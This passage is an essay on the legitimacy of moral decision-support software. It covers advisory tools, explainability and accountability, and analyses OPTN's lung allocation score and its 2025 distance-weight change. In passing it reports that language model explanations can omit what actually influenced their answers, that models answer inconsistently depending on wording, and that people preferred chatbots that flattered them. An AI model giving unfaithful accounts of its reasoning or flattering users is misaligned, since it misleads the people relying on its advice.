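Software that only advises avoids part of the objection from right reasons. A doctor might read in a program's output that a patient's refusal may come from a misunderstanding. If she asks him about it and finds that he does understand, she can accept his refusal because it is his decision. If she accepts it only because of the program's recommendation, she may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. The philosopher Alison Hills made a similar point in 2009 about people who accept one another's moral conclusions on trust, so the problem isn't limited to machines.

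Sparrow's objection is also much weaker if the doctor is prepared to defend the decision to the patient's family as her own, but not if she tells them that the system advised it. The argument from virtue then applies mainly to her. She can have the right feelings and break the news gently even if the software can't, but only if she gets enough practice to learn how.

To make the judgement her own, a decision-maker needs to see the considerations as well as the conclusion. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a Danish trial in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without explaining why. The software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts didn't significantly increase the number they identified. Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have contributed,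 though nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. METHAD at least lets a doctor see how much each principle counted. Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that these explanations can omit what influenced the answer.

Human review helps less with the limits of computation. A social worker can often tell whether a proposed package would suit a family, even if she would never have thought of it, but she can't tell whether it is the best of a billion possible packages, because that would mean comparing it with the rest.

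Biased advice may also influence the person who reviews it. Cheung and colleagues didn't study how much it sways people, and Maier calls this an open question. A doctor who asks a model whether she should withdraw a treatment can check for bias by asking in a new conversation whether she should continue it. If the model answers "no" both times, its answers depend on how she worded the question and don't tell her what she owes the patient.

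## Who may authorise a machine to weigh moral considerations

A verdict can be correct and still lack legitimacy. A retired judge who reads about a burglary in the newspaper may work out exactly the sentence the burglar deserves, but the right to impose a sentence belongs to the judge who hears the case, even if he gets it slightly wrong. Similarly, suppose a model gives a doctor the same sensible advice however she words her question, and passes every other test of moral competence. The patient's family could still ask who decided that a model should weigh his refusal of treatment against his chance of recovery.

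Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, sort most theories of legitimacy into two groups. A decision's legitimacy depends on the state of affairs it brings about in substantive theories, and on how people reached it in procedural theories. In the paper's example, a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. The vote may satisfy a procedural theory, but the result would fail almost any substantive one. Most people want both a fair procedure and a tolerable result, so neither kind of theory seems enough alone.

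A consequentialist has reason to care about legitimacy because people resist decisions they don't accept. Meinard and Tsoukiàs mention a study of where to put fire stations, which New York's fire department commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, around 1970. The study succeeded technically, but political disputes and conflict with the trade unions followed, and the changes achieved far less than they might have. This reason applies only to people with enough power to obstruct a decision, though, and a family under investigation usually has very little.

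Equal treatment doesn't establish legitimacy either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, observe that many firms can fairly easily equalise their decisions between groups without asking whether they should be making those decisions at all. Making facial analysis software recognise every race equally well does not reassure people who fear that a government will use it to oppress them.

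### Authority to decide

People can hand over only decisions that are theirs to make. A patient may ask a program to weigh a longer life against an easier one on his behalf, but he can't authorise it to weigh his need for the last intensive-care bed against his neighbour's. An institution has to authorise that comparison, and owning a good program doesn't give it the right to do so.

Governments need a particularly strong justification for their decisions. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, explain that the law often requires government decisions to have a rational basis because the government alone makes many of the most serious ones. A family can't take its case to another child-welfare office the way a rejected loan applicant can try another bank. Private firms are often legally free to decide for bad reasons, though Barocas and colleagues think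 lenders and employers still owe people a justification when much is at stake.

Authority can also pass to people whom nobody chose. Suppose a legislature grants home care to anyone without "adequate help nearby", and the programmer who has to turn this into code counts any relative within ten miles as help. That limit now determines who gets a carer, though no legislator voted for it. Barocas and colleagues, following the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describe programmers in this position as usurping the power to define policy, even when they don't want to. METHAD raises a similar problem. The ethicists whose answers set its weights were competent to advise on 69 cases, but no hospital or legislature had appointed them to set priorities for every later patient.

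### Reasons a person can assess

Barocas and colleagues reject the comparison, often made in defence of software, between opaque programs and opaque people. Institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or university admissions to one person's private judgement. They use rules, records and several officials, partly because individuals are inconsistent and hard to understand. Katherine Strandburg, whom Barocas and colleagues quote, argues that institutions demand reasons because people are inscrutable, not because anyone expects an accurate account of their thinking. A judge's written reasons may leave out what actually influenced him, but the defendant can still check whether they justify the sentence.

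If a decision were merely consistent, the defendant would have nothing to check. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. He applies the same rule to everyone but has no good reason for it. A predictive model uses a fact only if it helps to predict the target, but people can still have good grounds to object to its decisions. Suppose the only shop sells small shoes in red and large ones in blue, and runners with large feet tend to be faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed, but a fast runner with small feet could rightly complain about being judged by it.

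Legislators sometimes restrict the use of facts that predict accurately. Many American states limit how far car insurers may consider events such as the death of a spouse, according to research by Barbara Kiviat that Barocas and colleagues describe. A widow who is short of money may be more likely to make a claim after a small accident, so ignoring her loss probably makes the estimate worse. The states seem to accept a worse estimate because she isn't responsible for her loss. They gave up some accuracy to keep a moral category, and they had the authority to do so.

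Meinard and Tsoukiàs consider decision support legitimate when somebody gives a justification that convinces the people it addresses, after actively searching for as many different counterarguments as possible. The search should include outsiders and people whom the process has ignored. The justification remains provisional because new objections can always appear. Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this standard to COMPAS, where arguments about fairness have been inconclusive because people define fairness in incompatible ways. In their view, COMPAS lacks legitimacy because it imposed one idea of fairness without discussion, whatever the merits of that idea.

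This test is useful because outsiders can usually find out whether any discussion took place. But Meinard and Tsoukiàs also claim that a thorough enough search would produce a justification that convinces everyone, which seems too hopeful. A patient who misses a transplant because someone else ranks above her may understand every argument for the ranking and still reject it. An institution can owe her reasons she can assess and a reply to her objections, but not an outcome she agrees with.

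### Correcting the facts and the formula

People also need a way to change a decision that has gone wrong. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that assessed whether people with illnesses were eligible for a state-funded carer. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A human official would have seen at once that the answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no place for that information. Barocas and colleagues argue that people will often volunteer such facts if allowed to, although institutions often justify ignoring them because they are expensive to collect.

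Correcting one person's record isn't enough when the formula is at fault. Some Black patients in the United States lost time on the kidney waiting list because of an equation that used race. In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's rules for allocating organs, required hospitals to seek corrections. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose at first by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change among other candidates.

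A patient couldn't have won this correction by disputing her test results, which may have been accurate. Someone had to know what was in the equation and challenge it. The remedy also came too late for anyone who had died while waiting.

### Someone to answer for the result

Software can leave people with nobody to challenge. Barocas and colleagues warn that it disperses responsibility, so that a decision seems to come from no one. They mention the hundreds of British postmasters convicted of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software. Nobody can cross-examine a program about its figures or fire it for getting them wrong, so some person or body has to take responsibility for them.

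Keeping a person in the decision doesn't fully solve this. The Austrian employment advisers had full authority to decide, and an adviser needs to answer for how she applied the policy, including accepting a particular woman's score. But she can't reasonably answer for the managers' choice of inputs or their decision that people with poor prospects should lose access to expensive training. The managers need to answer for those. If the agency treats her signature as covering everything, she takes the blame for their choices.

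### The case for publishing the weights

Private human judgement often meets none of these conditions. Suppose a surgeon has one pair of donor lungs and chooses between two patients by instinct. The patient he passes over may never learn that he made a choice, let alone why. Even a committee that debates its rules can leave its reasons obscure. For example, according to Barocas and colleagues, the American housing authorities that Johnson and Zhang studied put veterans above households with especially heavy rents. The policymakers may have wanted this ranking, but they rarely explain it.

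A formula with published weights would at least make the preference visible. Anyone could see how many points a veteran gets, work out who loses as a result and ask the authority to defend the number. The formula would also apply the same weights to every veteran, whether or not the official likes them. This is a gain in procedural justice, the fairness of the way people reach a decision. The choice of five points rather than ten would still need a justification, but people can demand one much more easily for a number than for an instinct.

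### Lungs by the point

OPTN has used such a formula for lungs since early 2023. Previously it sorted candidates into groups, such as people with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them within each group. The ranking combined how urgently a patient needed a transplant with how long he would probably survive in the year after it, as OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Allocation Score* explains. The new composite allocation score puts everyone on one list. It rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on eight attributes, multiplies each rating $R_k$ by a weight $W_k$, and adds the results:

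$$\text{Score} = \sum_k W_k R_k$$

The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, lists the current weights. Urgency and predicted survival over the five years after a transplant get 23.6 points each. Candidates who joined the list as children get 18.9, and a short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's adds up to 15. Having once donated an organ gets 4.7, as does each of three traits that can make a suitable donor hard to find (blood type, antibodies and height).

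Outcome estimates account for just under half of the points. The points for former donors don't depend on a prediction. HRSA describes them only as a way to increase access, but they look like a way of giving something back to people who donated. The points for blood type seem to be based on a different idea, that a patient shouldn't wait longer because of a trait she can't change.

The rating scales contain moral choices as well. If $d$ is the number of days a patient would live, on average, in the next 365 without a transplant, then

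$$R_{\text{urgency}} = \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

A 100-day drop in expected survival adds 1.4 points to a candidate's score if it is from 365 days to 265, but 14.4 points if it is from 100 days to zero. HRSA explains that the scoring curve magnifies differences among the sickest people, who may not live to get another offer.

Suppose two adults are waiting for the same lungs. The woman would live 100 days of the next year without them and 1,200 days of the next five years (1,826 days) with them. The man would live 250 days without them and 1,500 with them over the same periods. She has blood type O, and her hospital is 900 nautical miles from the donor's. He has type A, and his hospital is 40 nautical miles away. The table leaves out prior organ donation, height and antibodies because neither patient has donated an organ and their points for the other two factors are equal.

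| Attribute | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Survival after transplant | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 5.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Total if distance had a weight of 10 | 34.7 | 32.5 |

The man gets the first offer. If distance had a weight of 10 points, with the other weights raised in proportion, the woman would get it, even with the same facts about both patients. The weight was 10 until May 2026. OPTN changed the distance scale at the same time, so the last row shows only the effect of changing the weight and doesn't reproduce the old scores.

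Children have a much larger advantage. In one of HRSA's examples, a ten-year-old who would live 247 days of the next year without a transplant scores 59.3, including 18.9 points for her age group. In another, a 69-year-old man would live only 200 days but scores 40.7, even with the points for a past donation. Someone who thinks urgency should come first can see from these scores how far OPTN disagrees.

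### Where the weights came from

OPTN used more than survival data to set these weights. It asked members of the transplant community to compare priorities in pairs, such as medical urgency against survival after transplant (OPTN, 2020). Valapour and colleagues report several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers how much people care about each factor from the choices they make. These rounds produced the weights for biological disadvantage and patient access. The lung committee then asked for further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect patients.

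This gives the score a better claim to legitimacy than expert opinion alone would. But the people who take part in such an exercise may not represent everyone on the waiting list, let alone people whose doctors never refer them. Meinard and Tsoukiàs see representation as one of the main obstacles to legitimacy, because convincing a group's representatives doesn't guarantee that the group would agree. A majority's preferences could also be unfair to a minority, so collecting preferences can't fully justify the score.

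In early results reported by the trade publication RT, patients had a lower risk of dying on the list or losing their place on it after the change. Those in the most urgent 5 percent were a third as likely to die waiting as under the system used before 2017. Other improvements in care since then may explain part of that difference.

The software that calculates the lung score weighs moral considerations only in a limited sense, since it applies weights that people chose and published. If a hospital asked a language model to rank the same patients, nobody could approve in advance the weight it would give each consideration. Researchers can estimate a model's priorities from its past choices, as Chandak and colleagues did, but no board has debated those priorities, and they may shift with the next update. A hospital could authorise the model to advise, but its claim to have authorised the model's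 balance between a child and a dying adult would be weak.

### The fifteen-point vote

The weight on distance rose because organisations that recover organs were not always following the list. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, HRSA found that more organs were going to people out of turn, and that the rise correlated with the new lung policy. An HRSA official said that about 15 percent of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. When many distant hospitals are near the top of the list, working through their replies takes hours, and staff may go out of sequence to place the organ faster. Giving more weight to distance was meant to shorten that process.

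OPTN's lung committee considered the idea on 17 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025). In simulations of the option that the Board later adopted, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, possibly by chance. Members worried that children and short patients might get fewer transplants. One pointed out that each hospital has an hour to reply and then half an hour per patient, so the first 20 places could take 11 hours however close together the hospitals were. Compliance had also improved in the previous two months without any change to the score.

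All twelve recorded votes were for leaving the weight unchanged while the committee watched the trend. When the vice chair asked for a fallback in case the Board insisted on acting, nine members chose a weight of 15 with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the higher weight as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025).

The Board had the authority to change the ranking, and its members voted on the record. It also had a serious reason, because staff who skip patients on the list replace the published weights with their own private discretion, and the patients they skip may never find out. But the Board consulted the public only afterwards. By Meinard and Tsoukiàs's account, it should have looked for counterarguments, including from patients, before changing the ranking. The change took effect about six months after the vote, which makes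 it harder to believe that the Board had no time to ask.

The change can be legitimate despite the committee's opposition. Lung specialists know best how a new weight would affect patients, but that doesn't entitle them alone to decide how much delay is worth how much risk. Because of their knowledge, the Board does owe them a detailed answer. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, whose statement Lung Transplant Foundation quotes, argues that OPTN had not shown that the remedy would work.

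Because the weights are public, critics could object to specific numbers. In a comment on OPTN's page, two doctors from Tampa argue that five-year survival already counts against older patients with scarred lungs, and that the new weight makes it harder for them to get organs from far away. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wants the old weights back, but if OPTN keeps 15 points for distance, he would take the extra five entirely from the points for children. Opponents of the change therefore disagree about which patients should lose priority.

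Nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website before the consultation closed on 3 July 2026. The comments show strong feeling, but many used a standard letter, and the Board should judge the objections by their content rather than their number. The emergency measure is provisional. Unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it, it will expire a year after it took effect, and the 15 points will lapse around May 2027.

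### Trust

Surveys of whether people trust a score or an artificial adviser can't establish its legitimacy. Meinard and Tsoukiàs distinguish the standards people use to judge legitimacy from the standards they should use. They also doubt that most people have a settled opinion to survey, since many start to form one only when asked. If winning people over were enough, the most manipulative adviser would be the most legitimate, so they also require a search for objections. The people in Myra Cheng's experiments preferred chatbots that flattered them, so a hospital that chose its adviser by patients' trust might well choose one that flatters patients.

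Trust still matters in practice, because patients who distrust a system may not join its waiting list or tell it the truth. Trust is also better evidence of legitimacy when people have seen the weights and know how to appeal. But a system can have either one without the other. A woman waiting for lungs may distrust the score because it has passed her over twice, even if OPTN has answered every objection to it. A lonely man may trust a chatbot to decide whether he should cut off his sister, though nobody has examined its priorities and nobody is accountable to her for the advice.
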